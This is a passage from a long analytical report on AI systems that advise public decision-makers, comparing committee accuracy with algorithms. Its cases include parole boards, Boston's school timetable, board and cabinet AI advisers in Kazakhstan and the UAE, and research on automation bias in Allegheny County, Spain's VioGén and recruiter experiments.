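Discussion also gives members a chance to catch each other's mistakes. A committee can reserve seats for tenants or a rural district, so that someone argues for interests that an AI system's designer might leave out of its objective. If the committee publishes its votes, the public can see who was responsible.

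Committee members who all read the same staff report will share its errors. Some will agree with the chair to avoid an argument. The result may also depend on who happens to attend, so two similar applicants can get different decisions.

### The accuracy a system has to beat

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose that each of five members gets a yes-or-no question of fact right 70% of the time, and that one member's mistakes tell you nothing about another's. The majority is right whenever at least three members are:

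- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

The total is about 84%. A system that is right 80% of the time therefore beats every member and loses to the committee.

The committee's advantage shrinks if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that in a share c of cases all five rely on one staff report, so they are all right together 70% of the time and all wrong together 30% of the time. In the other cases they judge independently. The committee's accuracy is then

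0.837 − 0.137c.

The committee and the system are right equally often when c = 0.27. When c = 0.5, the committee is right 77% of the time, which is less often than the system.

Conformity can remove the advantage completely. If two of the other four members always vote with the chair, she controls three of the five votes, and the committee is right 70% of the time, the same as if she decided alone. Even when members vote independently, two separate panels like the one above would disagree on the same file 27% of the time, while a fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same file.

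The same arithmetic can show how a committee should use the system's advice, if the system's mistakes are unrelated to the members' mistakes.

| Arrangement | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| One member | 70% |
| System alone | 80% |
| Five members who all adopt the recommendation | 80% |
| Majority of five members | 84% |
| Majority of four members and the system | 86% |
| Majority of five, but the system settles 3–2 votes | 88% |

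Any member deciding alone would be more accurate by following the system. But if all five members follow it, the committee's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%.

The arrangement in the last row works because a 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single member. A 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, so the system shouldn't overturn it. The arrangement requires members to vote before they see the recommendation, and it applies only to questions of fact. If a committee splits 3–2 over how much a bus passenger's time should count, there is no error for the system to correct.

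### Students who set interest rates

Real committees talk before they vote, so their accuracy could be higher or lower than this calculation suggests. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) compared groups with individuals on two laboratory tasks, a statistical puzzle about an urn and a game that imitates monetary policy. They report that groups made better decisions on average, by almost the same margin in both tasks. Groups were also no slower than individuals, and those that needed a unanimous decision did about as well as those that used majority rule.

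The journal version, *Are two heads better than one?*, reports that the groups weren't simply adopting the view of their average, median or best player, so the discussion itself seems to have mattered.

Blinder and Morgan, in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the monetary experiment and found that groups of eight beat groups of four by a very small and often insignificant margin. In the voting model above, with a coin toss for ties, going from four members to eight would raise accuracy from 78% to 87%. The comparison is loose because the players earned scores in a game instead of being right or wrong. Still, the small gain in the experiment suggests that people in the same group made many of the same mistakes, or that four people had already worked out most of what eight could. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

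Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2002), in *Committees versus individuals*, ran a similar game at the Bank of England with students from the London School of Economics, who played alone and in committees of five. The committees did better. The researchers later attributed part of the gain to committees' ability to cancel out bad play. For example, if four members propose rates of 3.00, 3.25, 3.25 and 3.50%, and a confused fifth proposes 6%, the average is 3.80% but the median is still 3.25%. They attributed a further gain to players learning from each other's choices.

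Neither team tested a machine, so these experiments don't show whether software would beat a committee, though they do show that an individual's score is too low a standard. The monetary game would suit a direct comparison because the experimenters wrote the simulated economy and can score any player against it. A language model could play the same rounds as the students, first alone and then as an adviser to a committee.

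### Parole boards with and without forecasts

Parole boards provide evidence from real committees. By the spring of 2013, decision-makers in Pennsylvania had begun receiving machine-learning forecasts of violent reoffending before parole interviews (Berk, *Projecting Violent Re-Offending in a Parole Population*, 2022). The forecasts came from a random forest, the same kind of model that ranked Boston's restaurants.

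*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compares the board's decisions with and without the forecasts, using what Berk calls a close approximation to a natural randomised experiment. The overall release rate apparently didn't change, but the mix of people released did.

Forecasts can reduce rearrests even if the release rate stays the same. Suppose a board would release 60 of 100 prisoners with or without forecasts, but the forecasts lead it to keep five people it would have released and release five others instead. If the first five each had a 50% chance of rearrest and the other five a 20% chance, the change would prevent 1.5 rearrests on average without keeping more people in prison. Berk concludes that the forecasts did, on balance, reduce rearrests. That conclusion is less secure than the one about the board's decisions, because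 it relies on a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of a threshold and needs more assumptions.

Pennsylvania's results compare a board deciding alone with a board that has forecasts. They don't show how well the forecasts would have done without the board, or whether the forecasts changed individual members' opinions or their discussions.

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) compared the decisions of New York's parole board with an algorithm's predictions. They used data on people the board released between 2012 and 2015 to predict who would be arrested within three years. They estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of arrests, either for all crimes or for violent felonies, while eliminating racial disparities in release rates.

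That is a large gap, but a constant arrest rate doesn't mean a constant number of arrests. If a board releases 200 people and 20% of them are arrested, there are 40 arrests, and if it releases 400 at the same rate, there are 80. A legislature might still prefer the larger release, since 320 people rather than 160 would be free and not arrested, but it would be weighing freedom against crime as well as correcting the board's errors.

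The comparison is also retrospective and has the selective labels problem. The board wasn't trying only to predict arrests, since New York law also requires it to consider whether a release would make light of the crime. Laqueur and Copus fairly describe their aim as measuring what is lost when decisions are based on something other than risk. They estimate how many people stay in prison for those other reasons or because of bad predictions, but their estimate can't show whether the other reasons are good.

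New York's board has also had its own risk tool, COMPAS Re-entry. The law professor Martha Rayner criticised the secrecy around it in an op-ed, which Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) summarises. If members were already reading its scores in the years Laqueur and Copus studied, then Laqueur and Copus's algorithm outperformed a committee that already had advice from a tool, and some of the board's poor record may be due to that tool or to how members used it.

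### Software that imitates the Federal Reserve

Several teams have built simulated committees from language models, mostly to predict what the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, will do. In *MiniFed*, Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave each model the role of a real member and ran a five-stage meeting. The models in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) start with different beliefs, some favouring higher rates and others lower, and each makes an initial decision before the debate. In *FedSight AI* (2025), Hou, Rao and colleagues have the simulated members read economic indicators and the Federal Reserve's reports on regional business conditions, then debate the options and vote.

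Hou and colleagues report that the best version of FedSight AI predicted 93.75% of decisions in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the real committee's 16 scheduled meetings. The committee often repeats its previous decision, so someone who always predicted a repeat, whether a rise, a cut or no change, would have got the direction right 12 times. A language model's training data may also have included reports of these decisions, unless the data ended before the meetings.

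These systems imitate a committee, and their accuracy measures how often they agree with it, so even a perfect score wouldn't make the software a good adviser. If the committee raises rates six months too late, a system that does the same will be scored as correct. To show that a simulated committee sets better rates than the real one, researchers would need an independent benchmark of good policy.

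Imitation could be useful in other ways. For example, a central bank's staff might use a simulated committee to predict objections to a proposal. But neither these studies nor a high score on the next sixteen meetings is evidence that a machine decides better than a committee.

### Boston's school timetable

Boston's public schools adopted a plan for start times produced by an optimiser, then abandoned it within weeks. The district had worked with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because it wanted teenagers to start later, which research links to better sleep and learning. Buses were the main constraint. If a bus serves one school at 7:15 and another at 8:30, the district needs fewer buses than if both schools start at 8:30. Giving teenagers a later start without paying for more buses therefore meant that many younger children had to start earlier.

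On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the new timetable, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. The timetable would have changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools, WBUR (2017) reported. The share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27% to over 94%, according to the Associated Press (2017). But some younger children would have started at 7:15 and finished at 1:15, and some elementary schools would have opened about two hours earlier.

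Parents protested, partly because they would have had to pay for more after-school care (GBH, *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times*, 2017). Civil rights groups and Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, also objected. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan because it had caused "more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

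Whether withdrawing the plan was a mistake depends on the objective. Under the plan, far more teenagers would have started school after 8 a.m. and the district would have kept its transport costs under control, as officials had said they wanted. An evaluator who scored the two timetables on those measures would count the withdrawal as an error.

Those measures leave out much of how a change affects a family. Suppose one plan moves ten schools by 30 minutes each and another moves two schools by two hours each. The second plan has a smaller total change, 240 minutes against 300, but a parent can often adjust to a half-hour change and may lose her job over a two-hour one. If disruption grows with the square of the change, the second plan is more than three times as disruptive as the first. A district that saves on buses while parents pay for after-school care also shifts some of the cost to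 them.

There was a good case for rejecting this plan, but the case for going back to the old timetable is weaker. Nearly three-quarters of the older pupils continued to start before 8 a.m., and WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* reports that Chang himself said the existing hours contained "institutional inequities". The families who gained from the old hours weren't necessarily those with the greatest need, and a protest doesn't show what the people who stay at home want. The district could have asked for a new plan in which no school's start time moved by more than, say, 45 minutes, then checked how many teenagers would still benefit and how many more buses it would need. Without that comparison or any measure of the effects on families, nobody can say that the old timetable was the better choice.

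The School Committee also did poorly. A committee is supposed to raise interests that a designer has missed, but this one approved the plan unanimously on 6 December, and the district held hearings only after parents had protested. The committee's full agreement with the software was no indication of what parents would accept.

Boston kept another of the MIT team's algorithms, one that plans bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that it cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. The district used it for at least two years. Using fewer buses is a much easier objective to define than a fair school day, and most families have little reason to care which route the bus takes.

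### A board seat with a vote in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that owns much of Kazakhstan's railway, energy and mining industries, has had a language model on its board of directors. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund introduced SKAI (short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, and its data include the board's decisions since 2008.

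At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Any competent analyst could have supplied this information. The same account shows that the number of producers fell from 516 to 497, and a good director might have asked why more money went to fewer firms.

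In January 2026, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said that SKAI had given an opinion on every agenda item in its six meetings so far and had voted in favour of practically all of them, as had the other members (BAQ.KZ, 2026). He said that a meeting has three to seven items, so SKAI had voted between 18 and 42 times.

If the seven human directors all vote yes, an eighth vote doesn't change the outcome. SKAI's opinions could have had more influence than its vote if directors read them before voting and changed their minds, but the fund doesn't appear to have published any of them. The high agreement has at least two innocent explanations. Boards often see proposals only after managers have settled the disputes, so there may have been little to oppose. And a model that draws on 17 years of the board's decisions will tend to favour whatever the board usually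 approves. Its errors would then resemble the directors', and its vote would add much less than the independent system's vote does in the table above.

It's doubtful that SKAI could lawfully hold the seat, because Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund relied on a special law under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Yersain Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the firm Unicase and not the fund's official, argues that this law only settles who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. TASS reported that the country's financial regulator took the same view in a January 2026 reply to an association of minority shareholders, saying that the natural-person rule applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones.

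The lawyer also asks who signs for SKAI when directors vote by post or electronically without meeting, since the law forbids directors to delegate their duties. In 2025, 16 of the board's 21 meetings took that form, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. If a staff member fills in the ballot, outsiders can't tell whether the vote reflects the model's output, the wording of the question, or a later edit.

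It is unclear whether SKAI is still on the board. In April 2026, Kazinform (2026) listed six people on the board and didn't mention SKAI, which could mean that the government had removed it or that the news agency had listed only the human members. Zhenis Kassymbek has since been appointed head of the fund (Kemelova, 2026).

### The cabinet adviser in the United Arab Emirates

In 2025 the government of the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member, without a vote, of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies from January 2026. In April 2026 it set a target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

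On 2 September 2026 the government launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and compare them with practice in other countries. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), the system also links each new topic to past cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation. It's unclear how the new adviser relates to the one planned for January, or whether the earlier system ever took part in a meeting.

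Thirty-two assistants could be worth far fewer than 32 independent opinions. If n advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 32 advisers with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Assistants built on the same language model could easily have correlated errors. The government hasn't said whether these assistants debate the same question or divide the work between them. If they divide the work, we can't tell much from their number about how well the advice is checked.

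An adviser without a vote can have more influence than SKAI, which had one vote of eight, because a recommendation that every minister reads before the discussion could sway all their votes. *Emirati experts* (2026), published by the state news agency WAM, quotes experts from the country who said that the system wouldn't replace ministers' judgement or accountability. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, said that its growing role should come with clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

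The public can't yet judge the advice, because reports of the launch don't quote any recommendations or say how many the cabinet has accepted, and they mention no plan to publish either. One of the system's stated principles is to protect the confidentiality of the matters ministers discuss, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). The cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with the adviser's support, so that work can continue and decisions come faster. If that means approving some decisions without a meeting, ministers would lose the discussion that seems to have helped the groups in Blinder and Morgan's experiments. The cabinet then backed a government-wide platform called FedAI in November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

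As with the Home Office's immigration tool, the need for secrecy doesn't justify withholding yearly totals of recommendations accepted, changed and rejected. To learn whether the adviser improves cabinet decisions, the cabinet would also need to record ministers' positions before they see the recommendation, and check a few years later which positions proved sound.

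## When officials follow advice too readily or reject it wrongly

A count of accepted recommendations wouldn't show whether ministers in the United Arab Emirates trust their AI adviser too much. Police in Spain reportedly keep 95% of the risk ratings that software gives to victims of domestic violence. That figure doesn't show whether the police trust the software too much either, although critics treat it as proof of blind trust. To find out whether officials rely on advice too much or too little, an evaluator has to compare cases where the advice was wrong with similar cases that officials decided without advice.

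### What each bias gets wrong

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, the official misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, an official might leave a child in a mouldy bedroom for 28 days because the system recommended a routine visit. In a commission error, the official follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by sending a surveyor urgently to a flat whose tenant has already said the leak is fixed.

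Algorithm aversion produces the opposite error, in which an official rejects correct advice and makes a worse decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, where a person could in principle establish the truth. Researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasts of people's behaviour, where even a good system is often wrong and its users see the mistakes. Public bodies do both kinds of work, so an evaluator shouldn't assume either bias in advance.

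Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. An official can do this without relying on advice too much or too little overall. Her errors affect the people she distrusts, because she accepts wrong advice about them that she would correct if it were about anyone else.

### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose housing departments in two cities use the same system to decide which reports of damp are urgent. During a test, surveyors visit every home within two days, so both departments learn whether each report was urgent. The system shows its recommendation in a random half of cases and hides it in the rest. In each set of 1,000 cases, the recommendation is right in 900 and wrong in 100. Officials in the two cities do equally well without advice.

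| | Advice hidden, either city | Advice shown, City A | Advice shown, City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the system when it is right | 720 of 900 | 870 of 900 | 820 of 900 |
| Decisions that match the system when it is wrong | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 91% | 91% |
| Correct decisions | 790 | 930 | 830 |

When officials see the advice, they agree with it 91% of the time in both cities. In City A, they follow 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but they make the same mistake in 30 of 100 such cases when they have no advice, so the advice adds only 10 mistakes. In City B, officials follow 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and the advice adds 60 of those mistakes, which makes the city's automation bias 60 percentage points. An evaluator who had no cases with hidden advice might blame the software for all 90.

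Officials in City B also reject 80 correct recommendations, compared with 30 in City A, so the same office can trust a system both too much and too little. City B still makes more correct decisions with the advice than without it, because the system is usually right. It would make even more, 900, if it accepted every recommendation. City A's officials make more correct decisions than the system would on its own.

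City A's small average could also hide selective adherence. Suppose half of the 100 wrong recommendations concern tenants who complain often, and officials without advice would make 15 mistakes in each half. With advice, they follow 35 of the wrong recommendations about frequent complainers and 5 of those about other tenants. The total is still 40 mistakes, but the advice has added 20 in cases about frequent complainers and removed 10 in cases about other tenants.

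Measuring any of this takes many cases. With 100 wrong recommendations in each half of the test, chance could easily produce the difference between City A's 30 and 40. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, so a department has to wait longer to see enough of them to learn how its staff respond.

### Dutch experiments on dismissing a teacher

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three online experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants played members of a school board who had to end the contract of one of three teachers. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two always conflicted. A random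 half of participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

Two of the experiments tested ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards. The other tested civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials relied partly on a discriminatory algorithm.

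| Participants | Source of the score | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dismissed the teacher whom neither source put last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | Algorithm | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| | Consultants | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| 904 citizens | Algorithm | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| | Consultants | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| 1,345 civil servants | Algorithm | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| | Consultants | 8.6% | 7.5% |

Most people followed the written evaluation. Citizens followed the score about equally often whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants, but civil servants followed the algorithm's score significantly less often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' response to the scandal. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and no longer significant.

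These results are evidence against a special deference to machines. They can't show whether the score misled anyone, because every participant saw one and we don't know how many would have dismissed the same teacher without it. The last column suggests that the score had little influence, since nearly as many people dismissed a teacher whom neither source ranked worst.

Automation bias was also easy to avoid in this task, because participants made only one decision and saw the conflicting evidence next to the score. A caseworker on her fiftieth file of the day has to look for such evidence and may not bother. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems.

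#### Whose low scores people believed

To test selective adherence, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in a random half of cases, and counted only participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment with citizens, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The evidence for this difference is weak, with a p-value of 0.042 on the preregistered one-sided test and 0.083 on a two-sided test.

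Most of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. They dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name in 12.9% of cases and the one with the Dutch name in 6.2%. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The experiment was too small to establish that the source of the score affected these decisions, but it gives little support to the fear that an algorithm lends authority to people's prejudices.

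Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0% against 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should give, since they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government.

Some evidence of selective adherence comes from real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study of bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. The judges may have known other things about these defendants, but a survey experiment with invented teachers can't rule out a bias that appears in court.

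### A fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, learned by accident how its staff respond to wrong risk scores. Workers on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflects the chance that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the foster care score is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", although a worker can still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

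A technical fault then gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. Most scores were still close to correct, but some families' scores were much too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done up to the end of 2017.

The workers hadn't ignored the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. With the tool, they investigated 71% of families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

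They were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Investigators then provided services to more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This difference in services is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on treating the recalculated score as the truth.

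Workers' handling of scores that were too high is harder to judge. They investigated 66% of all families with the mandatory label, and 57% of those who had the label by mistake. Workers therefore showed some ability to spot the errors, but they still investigated these families more often than the 45% average. The label may have led them to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone, especially as closing a labelled report required a supervisor's approval. Or these families may have looked worrying even without the label, since most of their correct scores were still fairly high.

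To settle this, the researchers would need to know how often workers investigated similar families before they had the tool. They couldn't reproduce the fault in the older records, so they couldn't identify the families the tool would have mislabelled. It is like knowing that City A's officials followed 40 wrong recommendations, but not that they would have made 30 of those mistakes anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers caught so many errors. The workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which contained the correct history even when the model's inputs didn't. They had also learned the job before the score existed. Workers who join the hotline today have never had to judge a case without the score, and may be worse at noticing when it's wrong.

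### Better advice and less effort

A more accurate AI system can lead people to put in less effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains why with a model of a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or check the candidate herself. In the model, checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort, C, measured on the same scale as the value of a correct decision. She checks only if the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds C.

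Suppose C is 0.2 and the AI is equally reliable in every case. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, she stops checking and gets 15% of her decisions wrong. Real checking doesn't always reveal the truth, so real recruiters would lose less accuracy by not checking, but they would still be tempted to stop checking when the AI is more reliable.

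Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with good mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's maths score. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AI systems, and those with a system knew how accurate it was. They also practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The averages below combine his estimated effects with the results of recruiters who had no AI.

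| Accuracy of the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while those with the 85% system spent no extra time. This difference in effort is the clearest result, and it's less certain that the extra effort made recruiters more accurate. On a ten-point measure that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system, but the difference was borderline statistically significant. Their shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

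Many recruiters also rejected good advice. Those with the 85% system could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time, so they must have rejected a correct recommendation for at least 11 applications in every 100. Even those with the almost perfect system went against it about 15% of the time. Experienced recruiters seem to have resisted the advice more. The almost perfect system raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters.

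Dell'Acqua concludes that organisations may get better results by giving people a less accurate AI, but these figures would be a strange reason for a public body to do so. Replacing the 85% system with the 75% one might gain a percentage point, whereas persuading recruiters to accept the better system's advice would have gained about 11. These recruiters had only the job applications to go on. The case for keeping people alert is stronger where they have important information that the system lacks, as child protection teams in Colorado did when they heard a new allegation.

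### Spain's 95%

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate how much danger a woman is in after she reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer enters her answers to a set of questions, and the software gives a risk level that helps determine what protection she gets, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Police can overrule the software, but officials said they accept its ratings about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried in The Star.

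Several sources give the same percentage, but they may not have measured it separately. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, repeats it. The Interior Ministry had refused to give Eticas its data, and ministry sources told elDiario.es that the audit relied on just 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments. A national agreement rate can't be calculated from 31 interviews, so Eticas may have taken the figure from the 2014 study.

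The 95% may also count some disagreements as agreement. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that officers can raise a score, and Eticas likewise said, in a statement reposted on the AI Incident Database, that officers raise it in 5% of cases. If officers can't lower a rating, or rarely try to, the 95% includes the cases in which they thought the software was too cautious.

Even a precise agreement rate wouldn't prove automation bias. According to the ministry, about 8% of women whom the software rated at negligible risk reported further harm. An officer who knew exactly which women these were would have raised only their ratings, and so would still have agreed with the software in about 92% of these cases. An overall rate can't show whether officers raised the right women's ratings, which is what matters.

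The deaths show that the ratings can be badly wrong. The New York Times found that in 55 of 98 killings covered by a judicial review, the software had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed since 2007 after an assessment, and the review covered only some of them. She argues that officers anchor on the rating and interpret everything else they learn in its light. That is plausible, but the deaths don't show how officers would have rated the same women without the software. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that nobody has done the studies needed to know how VioGén influences police and courts.

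The ministry could measure how often officers abandon their own higher rating after seeing a lower one from the software, without putting anyone at risk. In a random tenth of cases, officers would record their rating before seeing the software's, and the police would protect each woman according to the higher of the two. The ministry could also count how often women whose higher ratings were abandoned later came to harm, although protection would prevent some of it.

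Spain changed the system in 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, the reform removed the "no risk" level, required police to collect more information about a woman's circumstances and introduced personal protection plans. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials called it a long-planned update. The 95% agreement rate predates these changes, so comparing it with a new one would be misleading. Suppose officers used to raise a woman's risk level from "no risk" to "low" in 3 of every 100 assessments. If the software now rates those women "low" from the start, the agreement rate rises from 95% to 98% even though officers are no more deferential than before.

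### Do the remedies work?

#### Committing to a judgement first

Noti and Chen describe an experiment on pretrial release in which people predicted most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. They repeated this arrangement in their own experiment with online workers. They scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of its error, so someone who puts the risk at 30% for a defendant who then behaves well scores 0.91. People without advice averaged 0.72, those who made their own estimate first and then always saw the algorithm's averaged 0.77, and the algorithm averaged 0.80.

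Advice helped, but committing to an estimate first didn't protect people from bad advice. In the earlier experiment, people's first estimate was better than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions. In about a third of those cases, they made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's.

First estimates also became less independent with practice. People who never saw advice put the risk at zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never put the risk at zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped putting it there, even in their first estimates. An office that relies on first estimates as a check should therefore give staff regular periods without advice.

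#### Advising only in selected cases

Noti and Chen trained their model to show advice only when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be better than the person's. The model was right about this 74% of the time, and people who worked with it scored 0.78, slightly more than those who always saw advice. People who saw advice in randomly chosen cases scored only 0.755. Advice has more influence when it is rare, but that doesn't help if it appears in the wrong cases.

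The improvement came with more missed risks. If a prediction above 30% counts as "high risk", people who received selective advice wrongly classified 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms, compared with 38% for people who always saw advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so selective advice would produce roughly 100 fewer false alarms and 30 more missed risks per 1,000 defendants. A court that considers a missed risk more than about three times as bad as a false alarm should prefer constant advice.

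Selective advice would also be awkward in an office. Officials would have to record a first judgement in every case, and they would soon learn to treat the absence of advice as a sign that their judgement was probably good enough. Training a model to give selective advice also requires past cases in which the right answer is known, and selective labels make those hard to get.

#### Planted errors

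A department could insert some wrong recommendations and see whether officials catch them, which would solve the problem of having too few mistakes to study. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, an official who handles 60 a day sees about one mistake a day, and her supervisor may not learn about it for months. Planting two a week in files where the department already knows the correct answer would give about 100 test cases a year.

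The fault in Allegheny County was an unplanned version of this. It showed that wrong scores can reveal how carefully staff check, but not that planting them makes staff more careful. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent longer on each application when they knew their system made more mistakes, which is indirect evidence that planting errors could help. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied on an algorithm less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, so planted errors could also teach officials to reject good advice.

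Planting errors in live cases would be hard to justify. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that it wouldn't be ethical to run a trial that randomly assigned wrong scores to child welfare cases. A department could use closed files instead, or make sure that a planted recommendation never takes effect, even if an official accepts it.

#### Explanations and more time

Explanations don't always help people judge an AI system's output. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct. In other research, explanations misled people. The Allegheny tool showed only a score. If it had listed the values behind the score, workers might have noticed a zero in the history field for a family with a long history. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original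 records, which had saved them from many errors.

That second possibility is a particular concern with language models, because they give fluent reasons for their advice. None of the experiments in this section used a language model. An explanation is most likely to help when it gives officials something they can check, such as the date of the last recorded visit.

Officials under pressure have less opportunity to check advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased over-reliance, and Eticas said that Spanish officers raise ratings less often when they feel overworked. But extra time doesn't ensure more checking. Dell'Acqua paid recruiters for an hour to review 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each. Recruiters using a system that was 85% accurate spent only 19 seconds on each application, no longer than those without AI, even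 though they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Holding people accountable for their decisions may do more to reduce automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of automated cockpits in which accountability had this effect. If an official expects a supervisor to review some of her acceptances as well as her overrides, she has a reason to read the file whichever way she decides.

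## Who answers for a decision the machine recommended

A supervisor can fairly hold an official responsible for following bad advice only if the official had a real chance to reject it. It's normally clear who signed a decision, but it's much harder to tell how much of it that person decided or who else should answer for it.

### Signing without deciding

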